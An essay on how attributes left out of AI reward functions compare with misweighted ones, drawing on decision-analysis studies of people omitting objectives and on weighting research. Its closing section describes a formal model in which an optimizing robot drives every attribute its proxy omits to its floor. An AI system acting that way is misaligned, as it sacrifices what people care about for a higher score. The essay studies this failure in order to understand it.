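# Missing objectives in AI reward specification: lessons from decision analysis

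## What does it mean to leave an attribute out of a reward?

Many AI systems are trained with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does or brings about. Developers write or train this rule, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that scores higher. An attribute left out of the reward function has no effect on the score. For example, if a delivery robot's reward covers only speed and battery use, a trip that scratches a parked car scores the same as an undamaging trip with the same speed and battery use.

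People can also leave out an attribute when they compare options by several standards. When Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked students what they wanted from an important decision, the students left out about half of what they later recognized as relevant (*Generating Objectives*, 2008). That result comes from decision analysis, a field that has spent half a century expressing what people want in a form that allows calculation. Its vocabulary applies to rewards with little change.

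### The vocabulary of decision analysis

Decision analysis is a set of methods for making hard choices explicitly, with stated aims, stated probabilities and a calculation that anyone can check. Ralph Keeney, one of its founders, described it to outsiders as "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complicated for common sense alone (*Decision Analysis*, 1982). Keeney's survey *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) divides the analyst's work into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences and evaluating the alternatives.

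An objective is something a person wants a decision to achieve, such as low cost or safety. An attribute is a scale that measures how far an objective is met, such as dollars per year for cost or injuries per million trips for safety. Some objectives have no obvious scale. A job seeker who wants good colleagues has to construct one, perhaps a rating from 0 to 10 after meeting the team, or settle for a stand-in such as staff turnover. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complained that analysts usually give this choice too little thought, and said an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

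Analysts also separate fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. In an example from Bond and colleagues, "increase my knowledge" is a means to "increase my salary" for a student who studies only to get a raise, but it is fundamental for one who enjoys knowing things. If learning matters to somebody only through later pay, and the pay attribute already covers later pay, then leaving learning out loses nothing, and including it counts the same benefit twice.

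In the 1975 survey, Keeney named the third step, quantifying preferences, as the weakest of the four. Much of the theory from that period deals with how to trade one attribute off against another once the list exists. Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed that theory in a book-length manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), which Wiley published the next year as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. By the 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney had turned to where the list comes from. People usually start from the available options and only afterwards ask what they want, which Keeney considers backward. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, a short version of the argument in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution standards. People who draft them have tended to look at parts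 per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the public what it cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

### The additive value function

Once the objectives and attributes are set, the analyst uses a value function to give each option a single number. In the definition Bouyssou and Pirlot use in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a function V represents a person's preferences if V(a) is at least as large as V(b) exactly when the person finds a at least as good as b. Some preferences cannot be represented this way. In an example from Morton's chapter *Multiattribute value elicitation* (2017), somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea. This person has no value function, because tea's value would have to be larger than itself.

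The commonest value function is a weighted sum:

v(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i, for instance a salary of $80,000. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score on a common scale, and the weight wᵢ sets how much a point on attribute i counts relative to a point on another attribute. If pay has twice the weight of location, one point of pay makes up for two lost points of location. A weight therefore means nothing apart from its scale, and "pay matters more than location" is not usable until the scales are specified.

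Analysts have used this formula on a large scale. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) describes a 1998 study for the US Air Force that compared 43 concepts for future systems on 134 attributes and added up the results.

Adding attribute scores is legitimate only under certain conditions, as Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) stress. The main one is preferential independence, which requires, for example, that the rate at which a person would trade pay for learning not depend on where the job is. Morton describes a house buyer whose preferences violate this condition. At a low price the buyer has money left for parties, so extra rooms are worth having, but at a high price they only add cleaning. Adding fails more sharply in health economics. Health economists measure a treatment's benefit by multiplying years of life by quality of life, because an extension of zero years is worth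 nothing however good the health.

What it means to leave out an attribute depends on the form of the function. In a weighted sum, leaving out attribute i is the same as setting wᵢ to zero. Leaving quality of life out of the health economists' product means treating every year as equally good. Most of the comparisons between omission and misweighting rely on the weighted sum, which is the simpler case.

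### Rewards as value functions

A reward function ranks behaviours as v ranks options, except that an optimization procedure makes the choice instead of a person. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the parallel exact. In it, a designer has preferences over policies, which are complete rules for how the system acts. A reward captures those preferences if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when the first policy's expected running total of reward is higher from some point in time onwards. This is the definition of a value function, with policies in place of options. Unlike a value function, though, a reward adds up over time, and the system maximizes an expected total because the outcomes of its actions are uncertain. (Decision analysts reserve the term "utility function" for scores that they can average over uncertain outcomes in this way.) At each step the reward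 can still be a weighted sum over attributes.

Driving shows how many attributes a realistic task may have. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls it "a *multiattribute problem*" and adds that the attributes have to reflect a large set of stakeholders whose interests vary with the situation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adopts almost all of the decision analysts' procedure. The designer starts from a description of the task, lists its objectives as exhaustively as possible, and keeps distilling them into more fundamental ones until these cover the task. The designer then chooses measurable outcome variables for each objective, keeps a subset that takes few resources to measure but still represents the causes at work, and fits weights to people's stated preferences. The fitting leaves a region of weights that agree with those preferences, so the method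 represents uncertainty about the weights but not about objectives missing from the list.

A reward model is a reward function learned from human judgments, usually by a neural network, rather than written as a formula. Typically, people see two answers from a language model and say which is better. The network learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the score in training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the method's optimization relies explicitly on the reward model alone. It also notes a tension in reducing many individual desires to a single function.

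A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. For example, a medical reply might earn three points for telling the patient to see a doctor and two for giving the correct dose. This is close to the simplest additive value function, where each vᵢ is 1 or 0 and the points are the weights.

The objective that designers give a system is a proxy for what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about L attributes of the world and a proxy that refers to only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They call the rest the "unmentioned attributes". They illustrate this with King Midas, whose wish for gold accurately stated only one of the things he wanted.

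### A choice among three jobs

Suppose an AI assistant has to pick one of three job offers for someone who cares equally about pay, learning, location and colleagues. Each offer has a score from 0 to 10 on each attribute, and every true weight is 1. The last three columns give the totals under the true weights, with the weight on pay doubled, and with colleagues left out.

| Offer | Pay | Learning | Location | Colleagues | True total | Pay doubled | No colleagues |
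|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 25 | 34 | 24 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 29 | 36 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 |

B is the best offer. An assistant that gives pay twice its correct weight still picks B, though B's lead over A shrinks from four points to two. An assistant that leaves out colleagues but weights everything else correctly picks A, which is comfortably ahead in its scoring. The job seeker ends up with an offer whose true value is 25 instead of 29.

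These numbers are invented to make the difference visible, and other numbers would give different results. If the assistant counts pay four times, A beats B by 52 to 50, so a wrong weight can also change the choice. Many omissions do no harm. B still comes first if the assistant leaves out only one of pay, learning or location. Leaving out colleagues changes the choice because A is far worse than B on that attribute and equal or slightly better on all the others. If all three offers had equally pleasant colleagues, the assistant could safely leave that attribute out.

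The example also shows that omitting an attribute is an extreme case of misweighting it. As the weight on colleagues falls from 1 towards zero, A overtakes B when the weight passes three sevenths, or about 0.43. Omission differs from other misweighting partly because it is harder to spot. A job seeker who reads the assistant's scorecard can see a doubled weight on pay and object to it, but the scorecard doesn't show that a column is missing.

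### How an attribute goes missing

Three quite different histories can lead to that missing column.

An attribute may be missing from a reward because nobody thought of it. A job seeker asked what matters in a job might list pay, learning and location, but would have included colleagues if someone had mentioned them. The experiments on people measure this kind of omission. Bond and colleagues had participants write down their objectives and then tick the relevant ones on a prepared list. They counted an objective as missing if a participant ticked it but had not written it down. Their figures therefore don't show how often an engineer leaves out something they know matters.

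Designers can leave an attribute out of a reward because they do not measure it, even though they thought of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. They had the other two in mind all along, so a longer brainstorm would not have helped. Among the causes of incomplete objectives, the paper lists designer error, sources of value that are hard to measure, and engineering cost, and only designer error has much to do with forgetting.

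A learned reward model can also miss an attribute that is in its data. Suppose the assistant learns its weights from the job seeker's past choices, and in all those past offers the score for colleagues equaled the score for location. A model that gives colleagues a weight of zero and location a weight of 2 will then reproduce every choice. For the three offers in the table, it gives A 31 points, B 28 and C 20, and recommends A. The job seeker already took colleagues into account in the past choices, so asking for a fuller list of objectives would not by itself correct the weights. The training data needs to include choices between offers where the colleagues are good and the location is bad, or the other way round.

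## How many of their own objectives do people leave out?

According to Bond and colleagues, researchers on decision making had generally assumed that people who know a subject can list what they want from a decision about it. *Exact Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2013) goes further, claiming that people are "excellent at listing issues" that bear on almost any decision, often even when they have no direct experience of it. Benjamin Franklin was less optimistic. He wrote in a 1772 letter that hard decisions are hard mainly because the reasons for and against don't all come to mind together, and when some appear, the earlier ones are no longer in mind.

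A person may write down seven sensible objectives for choosing a job and still miss seven more that they would have agreed with at once. To find out how many objectives people miss, Bond and colleagues compared each person's list with a second, longer list.

### How the experiments worked

In all three studies, participants wrote down their objectives for an important decision, then ticked the relevant items on a prepared master list of about thirty objectives. Next, they marked which of the ticked items matched something they had already written. Finally, they ranked or rated the ticked items by importance.

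Matching divides the ticked items into self-generated objectives, which the participant had already written down, and recognized objectives, which the participant had not. If a student ticks eight items and matches three of them to their original list, the other five are recognized objectives, and the omission rate is five eighths. A participant could match one written objective, such as "career", to several items on the master list.

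### Three studies of business students

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choosing an MBA program | Choosing an MBA program | Choosing a summer internship |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated objectives | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized objectives | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
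| Recognized, as a share of ticked | 56% | 54% | 53% |

Study 1 took place at a charity event for MBA students from eight universities on the US East Coast and lasted about 15 minutes. The students imagined that they were planning to take an MBA but had not yet chosen a school. They had 19 blank lines for their objectives and filled 7.4 of them on average. Nobody filled more than 14, so nobody ran out of space. The researchers had compiled the master list by brainstorming among themselves and talking to earlier MBA students. It included "personal growth potential" and "geographic location".

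Each student then ranked the ten most important objectives. Students tended to have written down what mattered most to them. They had missed 56% of all the objectives they ticked, but about 40% of their top ten (4.0 objectives on average) and 28% of their top five (1.4 on average). Ten percent of students had missed their most important objective. Although 71% had missed at least one of their top five, that figure sounds worse than it is because it includes students who missed only one.

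These rankings may have been biased, because the students had only just finished matching and knew which objectives were their own. They might have ranked those higher to look competent, or because they assumed that whatever had come to mind first must be important. In Study 2, executive MBA students circled their top ten without ordering them, and about a week later the researchers emailed each student those ten items to rank. This time 35% had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Within the top ten, self-generated objectives had an average rank of 5.1 and recognized ones 5.8, where 1 is the most important.

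Bond and colleagues infer that Study 1 had understated the problem. Perhaps it had, but the delay was not the only change. The participants were also different, and people who rank ten items by email a week later may do it carelessly. If they ranked at random, a recognized objective would come first about 38% of the time, because 38% of the top ten were recognized objectives. That is close to the 35% in the study. The rankings weren't entirely random, since self-generated objectives still came out slightly ahead. But careless ranking may explain as much of the jump from 10% to 35% as participants' real priorities do.

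Study 3 examined a decision the students were actually making, their choice of internship. The researchers emailed about 250 first-year MBA students during internship interview season. Thirty-three who had not yet settled on an internship took part, for $20 each and a chance at a gift certificate, and 28 finished. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder about halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. The researchers wrote the master list only after collecting the students' own lists, which they drew on.

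About five days after ticking objectives on the master list, the students rated each of their objectives from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). The objectives they had generated themselves averaged 7.4 and the ones they had only recognized on the list averaged 6.8, a small but statistically reliable difference. Everyone also rated two items that the researchers had added. The bogus objective "allows me to mentor other employees" averaged 2.9. No student had mentioned it, and it was not on the master list. The baseline objective "helps me improve my communication skills", which only five participants had ticked, averaged 4.7.

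Even after thinking about a real and pressing decision for a week, the students left out slightly more objectives than they wrote down. Recognized objectives outnumbered self-generated ones by a statistically significant margin only in Study 1, so "about half" is a safer description of the three results than "more than half".

### Twelve executives at Seagate Software

Bond and colleagues added a case from Keeney's consulting work in which the participants had more to lose by forgetting an objective than students filling in a questionnaire. In the mid-1990s Seagate Technology, a large maker of disk drives, bought about a dozen software firms and had to turn them into one company, Seagate Software. In his original account, *Developing a Foundation for Strategy at Seagate Software* (1999), Keeney describes the aim of the work as a complete set of company objectives, built from discussions with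 key people from several of the acquired firms.

Keeney interviewed 12 Seagate Software executives for about an hour each. They began by naming any hopes or plans they had for the company. Keeney then asked about subjects they had barely touched, with questions such as "What are Seagate Software's objectives for its customers?" Afterwards, each executive could correct or add to a written list of the objectives they had named and a diagram of how these were connected. Keeney merged the 12 lists into 39 specific objectives in eight categories. Each executive had named 14.2 of the 39 on average, or 36%. The longest list covered 23 and the shortest eight.

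Only six of the twelve executives had mentioned increasing shareholder value, and only one had named anything to do with society. Some of the six who left out shareholder value probably thought it too obvious to mention, rather than forgetting it. Neither the Seagate interviews nor the student experiments can distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the objective is missing from the list someone would use to write a reward function.

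Bond and colleagues describe the 36% as a share of the objectives that the executives "later recognized as relevant". The evidence doesn't fully support that description, because the executives did not each mark which of the 39 items they considered relevant. Keeney presented the combined list to them as a group, and the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted. A manager who doubts three or four of the 39 items may well not object in a meeting. Combining the lists also lowers the percentage. If the twelve executives cared about partly different things, each would have covered only part of the combined list even after listing everything they cared about. The 36% therefore mixes omissions with ordinary differences between people, and it shouldn't count as a more severe version of the students' result.

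The executives, however, had good conditions for making complete lists. They knew the business, had plenty of time, got verbal prompts, and could revise their answers. Nobody came close to listing all 39 objectives, which makes it less likely that the students' gaps were due only to the questionnaire.

### How much of the gap comes from the method?

Because ticking a box takes no effort, a student who sees "is enjoyable to do" on a list of internship objectives may well tick it even if enjoyment would not have affected their choice. If many ticks are of this kind, the measured omission rate overstates how many of their own objectives people leave out.

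Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous, so they had no reason to look thorough, and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked just for that. The anonymity argument is weak for Studies 2 and 3, because the researchers emailed each participant a list made from that participant's answers. The ratings argument is stronger, because recognized objectives averaged 6.8 out of 9 and filled about four places in the top ten. The students also left about half of each master list unticked, so they were not agreeing to everything.

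The two added items in Study 3 are less useful than they look. The low rating for the bogus item shows that the students read what they rated, but the item wasn't on the master list, so it couldn't reveal whether they ticked objectives carelessly. Most of the students who rated the baseline item had earlier left it unticked, so the higher scores for recognized objectives show only that students rated things they had ticked above something most of them hadn't. A tougher test would have included several plausible but unimportant objectives in the master list and counted how many the students ticked.

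Lack of effort could also produce long lists of recognized objectives. A bored participant might write down three objectives, then tick fifteen on the master list. Bond and colleagues argue that if this were the explanation, the people who wrote the least should have recognized the most, giving a negative correlation. In Study 1 the correlation between the two counts was slightly positive (r = 0.18) and not statistically different from zero. This argument isn't very strong, because some people write a lot and tick a lot whatever the question, which raises the correlation and can hide the effect of boredom. Study 3, which gave students a week to think, is more persuasive, although it had no comparison group that answered immediately, and the researchers report no check on how the students used the week.

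The master list also determines what can count as missing. A longer or more finely divided list gives people more to recognize. The internship list has separate entries for "enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm". A student who wrote "good for my career" and matched it to only one of these would seem to have missed the other two. In Study 1 the students also wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that had no counterpart on the master list, and the analysis dropped them. Counting them as self-generated lowers the omission rate from 56% to 49%. Omissions can also be undercounted, because an objective that neither the student nor the researchers thought of doesn't enter the count.

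Bond and colleagues believe that the matching step made the students' lists look more complete than they were. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts", and another matched a multicultural group of coworkers to the chance to interact with senior managers. In Study 2, students wrote 5.9 objectives on average but were credited with 6.6 self-generated ones after matching, which also suggests that they matched generously. The procedure could therefore understate how many objectives people leave out, as well as exaggerate it. But the researchers did not publish a count without the doubtful matches or have independent judges redo the matching, so the size of this effect is unknown.

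The mixing of means and fundamental objectives is a more serious problem for someone writing a value function. "Enhances my resume" is a means to a better job for nearly everyone, yet the study counts it as an omission even if the student has already listed the better job. Bond and colleagues did not separate the two kinds because the line between them differs from person to person. They conclude that people overlook both, but they give no separate figures. So "about half" is the share of relevant considerations, including means, that people fail to write down. The share of attributes missing from a well-constructed value function could be much lower, but these studies cannot show by how much.

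Apart from the Seagate executives, the participants were all MBA students thinking about their own careers. Quite a few dropped out, and the researchers had to discard 22 of 84 questionnaires in Study 1 and 32 of 102 in Study 2. Bond and colleagues regard current MBA students as a hard test of their hypothesis, since people who have recently chosen a business school ought to know what matters in choosing one. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well people list objectives on behalf of somebody else, as most reward designers have to do.

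None of the studies measured whether anyone chose badly. Bond and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence on this, though they expect incomplete lists to lead to worse decisions. The harm may be smaller than the number of missing objectives suggests, because real options remind people of what they left out. A student who forgot to write down "location" will notice that an internship is on the other side of the country. An optimizer working from a fixed reward function can't add a missing objective in this way.

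Bond and colleagues also note that a model fitted to people's choices will often suffer from omitted variable bias if it includes only the attributes those people reported as important. The estimated weights of the included attributes will partly reflect the effects of missing attributes correlated with them, so omissions can also cause misweighting.

### Did the objectives exist before the list?

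If we call a recognized objective "left out", we assume that the student already had it. Much research on preferences casts doubt on that assumption. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed some 25 years of experiments in which how people were asked changed what they seemed to want.

In one experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino a choice between two bets. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often. The researchers also asked each person for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists who suspected a flaw repeated such experiments with larger stakes and tighter controls,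 but these preference reversals mostly persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repeated play, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Slovic concludes that when people make important and complex choices, such as which job to take, they construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off "some 'master list'" in their heads. One way they do this is by bringing in new attributes that favor an option they already lean towards.

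The wish to defend a past decision could have affected Studies 1 and 2, because the students had already chosen their business school. A student at a school with helpful alumni might tick "alumni support" on the master list just because it justified that choice. Bond and colleagues considered this possibility and do not see how it would explain the gap between the two kinds of objective. It could explain part of the gap if the list offered justifications that the student had never thought of. But Study 3 used a decision that was still open and found almost the same omission rate, so self-justification probably accounts for little.

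Most of Slovic's evidence also concerns weights rather than the list of attributes. The gamblers saw both the odds and the prizes every time. In a road safety experiment that Slovic describes, two-thirds of one group chose a program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Another group saw the same two programs with one number missing and filled it in so that the programs became equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Both groups considered lives and money but weighted them differently. These experiments are good evidence that stated weights are unstable, and so that misweighting is common, but weaker evidence that people invent an objective because a list offers it.

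Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, take a position in between. On their account, people work out what they like by searching their memory, and they recall whatever the situation makes easy to recall. In one experiment they describe, the first page of an online furniture store had either a background of clouds, which bring comfort to mind, or a neutral one. Shoppers who saw the clouds more often chose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. Presumably these shoppers already cared about comfort, and the picture only reminded them of it. A master list may work similarly, except that it names the objective outright.

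However, searching memory can also change what is in it. Weber and Johnson cite research in which answering a single question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer increased people's purchases by about a third several months later. A student who ticks "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers" may likewise care more about this objective afterwards.

The data from Bond and colleagues cannot separate these possibilities, because nobody in their studies made choices before seeing the master list. A fairly simple experiment could separate them. Students would first choose between pairs of invented internships, then write down their objectives, and finally see the master list. If the objectives they recognized on the list helped to predict their earlier choices, the students had them all along.

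How much the answer matters depends on what the list is for. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than to archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. It proposes a "building code" for doing this well, with different rules for prediction and design. An analyst predicting which internship a student will take tomorrow should be wary of objectives that came up only because a list mentioned them. Someone designing a system to act for the student has more reason to include them, so long as the student still agrees with them later. If the list partly created those objectives, though, the omission rate is no longer a simple error rate, because the student had no complete earlier list to fall short of.

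### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

There seems to be no published direct replication of the three student studies, successful or failed, so the figure rests on only 160 students. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports further experiments by the same team on the causes of omissions. The closest work to an independent test is *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019), which studied how well individual brainstorming works with real stakeholders.

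Practitioners have meanwhile started using the master list. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), the researchers interviewed stakeholders individually about an energy planning decision. They combined brainstorming with a master list drawn from earlier studies and revised the list as the interviews went on. Such work relies on the 2008 finding but doesn't test it.

Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), avoided personal decisions because individual tastes differ so much that a credible reference set of objectives is hard to establish. They instead compared objectives written by language models with sets that decision analysts had published for organizations and policy makers. Bond and colleagues partly addressed the problem of differing tastes by letting each student choose the relevant objectives, but only from those the researchers showed them.

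Simon and Siebert also asked Keeney to look at two lists of objectives that a small language model, GPT-4o Mini, had produced for decisions about evacuating large buildings. Both lists omitted the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives, and Simon and Siebert gave them 1.5 out of 7 for completeness. Keeney commented that both were "better than most individuals could create". This is one expert's impression rather than a measurement, but Keeney evidently still had a low opinion of unaided lists 17 years after the experiments.

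## Does a missing attribute do more harm than a wrong weight?

Leaving objectives off a list does not always lead to a worse decision. In the job-offer example, the best offer still ranked first after most single omissions, and also after the weight on pay was doubled. Which error does more harm depends largely on whether someone then picks from a few existing options or a system searches for whatever scores highest. Decision analysts studied the first case, and mostly examined errors in the weights.

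### Why wrong weights often cost little

Psychologists who want to predict something like success in graduate school usually have several measurements of each person and must decide how much weight to give each one. The standard method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared regression with "improper" models, whose weights come from a cruder method, such as setting them all equal, guessing them or drawing them at random.

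Dawes compared ways to predict how faculty would later rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings (1 would be a perfect prediction), although just 23 students had usable committee ratings. Weighting the three attributes equally gave a correlation of 0.48. Regression weights fitted to half of the students predicted the other half's ratings less well than equal weights did.

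| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, drew 10,000 sets of random weights per study, fixing only the direction in which each measurement should count. Even these did at least slightly better than the judges, and often much better. Equal weights beat regression on new cases in three of the four rows, because regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per measurement to produce reliable weights.

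Dawes explains these results by a "flat maximum", a term he takes from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. It means that weights near the best ones perform almost as well. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), von Winterfeldt and Edwards wrote about the rewards that experimenters pay people for accurate responses in perception experiments. They found that a participant could respond quite differently from the ideal and lose almost nothing, a fact they said researchers had already rediscovered about a dozen times. This happens because a smooth curve is level at its maximum. Near that point, the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error a tenth as large causes about a hundredth of the loss.

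*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) reports a 1976 result by Wainer on the effect of using equal weights instead of the true ones. When there are two attributes, and the true weight of each may lie anywhere between a quarter and three quarters, equal weights reduce the share of variation explained by at most 2.1% on average.

All this concerns the weights, and the choice of attributes is another matter. As Dawes and Corrigan saw it, success depends on picking the right variables and then adding them up. One of Dawes's examples shows how much a second variable can matter. Twenty-seven people kept a record of how often they made love and how often they argued with their partner. The first number minus the second had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were together. Neither number predicted happiness to a statistically significant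 degree by itself. The weights could hardly have been cruder, but the prediction needed both variables. (With 27 people, of course, "not significant" may still hide a real effect.)

Dawes thought people were good at choosing which variables to consider. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had noted did. Dawes's view is hard to reconcile with the later finding that people leave out about half of their own objectives. However, the studies in the table could not have detected omissions. The judges and the formulas used the same measurements, so leaving out an important one would have lowered the figures in every column.

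### What changes when attributes conflict

McClelland accepted the mathematics behind equal weighting but denied that it applies to most decisions. Equal weighting works well when the attributes are positively correlated. For example, students with high test scores also tend to have high grades, so almost any weights will rank the students similarly. But when options that are good on one attribute tend to be bad on the other, the ranking depends on the weights.

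The formula in McClelland's report also lets us compare a wrong weight directly with a missing attribute. Suppose two attributes have equal spread and matter equally, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A score that leaves one out has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with true value. The table compares this with the correlation for a score that includes both but gives one three times the weight of the other.

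| Correlation between the attributes | Score with weights 3 to 1 | Score with one attribute missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

In every row, a missing attribute does more harm than a wrong weight. Both errors do more harm when the attributes conflict.

McClelland argues that such conflict between attributes occurs in nearly every decision worth analysing. Nobody needs weights to reject an option that is worse than another on every attribute. Among the remaining options, one that gains on one attribute must lose on another. For two attributes, he puts the typical correlation among these options between −0.7 and −1. With more attributes, the average correlation cannot be as negative. For eight, it cannot go below −0.14 if all pairs are equally correlated.

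A decision maker takes only one option and doesn't need an accurate ranking of the rest, though, so correlations aren't quite the right measure. McClelland also calculated how much value a decision maker loses by using the wrong weights. In his main example, the options lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0), which is best on the first attribute and worst on the second, to (0, 1). The true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. He gives the results for equal and reversed weights, and the same arithmetic gives the rows for omissions.

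| Weights used | Option chosen | True value | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 (correct) | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.79 | 100% |
| Equal | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | about 90% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (reversed) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.47 | 60% |
| Second attribute omitted | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 95% |
| First attribute omitted | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 32% |

Leaving out the less important attribute causes a 5% loss, about half the loss from weighting the two equally. Leaving out the more important one causes a 68% loss, the largest in the table. So in a choice like this, an omission is not automatically worse than a wrong weight, and the harm depends greatly on which attribute is missing. The business students tended to remember their important objectives, but not always.

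When trade-offs are sharper than the quarter circle's, omitting the less important attribute can be far better than weighting both equally. Equal weights then lose as much as 46.7% of the attainable value, while putting all the weight on the more important attribute never loses more than 10%. When trade-offs are very weak, so that some option is nearly perfect on both attributes, equal weights are usually better. McClelland concludes that ranking the attributes correctly by importance gives most of the accuracy a decision needs.

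In one practical case, the Automobile Club of Southern California rated 24 cars on 11 attributes. Equal weights picked a car that scored 59 points under the club's own weights, compared with 68 for the best car. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance picked the best car.

The other case is the Denver police department's choice of handgun ammunition in 1974. The police chief wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop a person from shooting back, and opponents objected that such bullets caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on stopping power and severity of injury, then weighted the two equally. The city adopted a bullet that was better on both attributes than the one in use. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, and compared with the old bullet it was. But McClelland points out that if stopping power deserved a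 weight of 0.7, the equally weighted choice had only 65% of the best available value. Much of the benefit came from considering the two attributes together, and better weights might have added more.

Decision analysts later studied missing attributes in their own right. In 1987, Barron published an article in *Decision Sciences* on how missing attributes influence the choice of a best option, and returned to the limits of equal weighting in *Limits and extensions of equal weights in additive multiattribute models* (1988).

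### A system that searches for the highest score

On McClelland's quarter circle, leaving out the second attribute leads to the option where that attribute is at its minimum. The loss is only 5% because that minimum is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when an attribute can fall much further and a system keeps optimizing until it reaches the highest score it can get.

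In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility U rises with every attribute. No attribute sᵢ can fall below its floor, bᵢ. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits the possible states. C also rises with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses up some of a shared resource such as money, time or attention.

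The human gives a robot a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The robot then changes the world gradually, within the constraint, and eventually either reaches the highest possible proxy score or raises the score without limit. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot works.

By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The robot could then lower it a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the robot had not yet reached the highest score and was not in its final state.

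This proof does not depend on how much the human loses. The robot gives up any amount of an unmentioned attribute for any gain in a mentioned one, however bad the trade is for the human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this alone does not make the outcome bad, since the attribute's lowest possible level may be tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's looser wording, the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if it changes too much in any direction.

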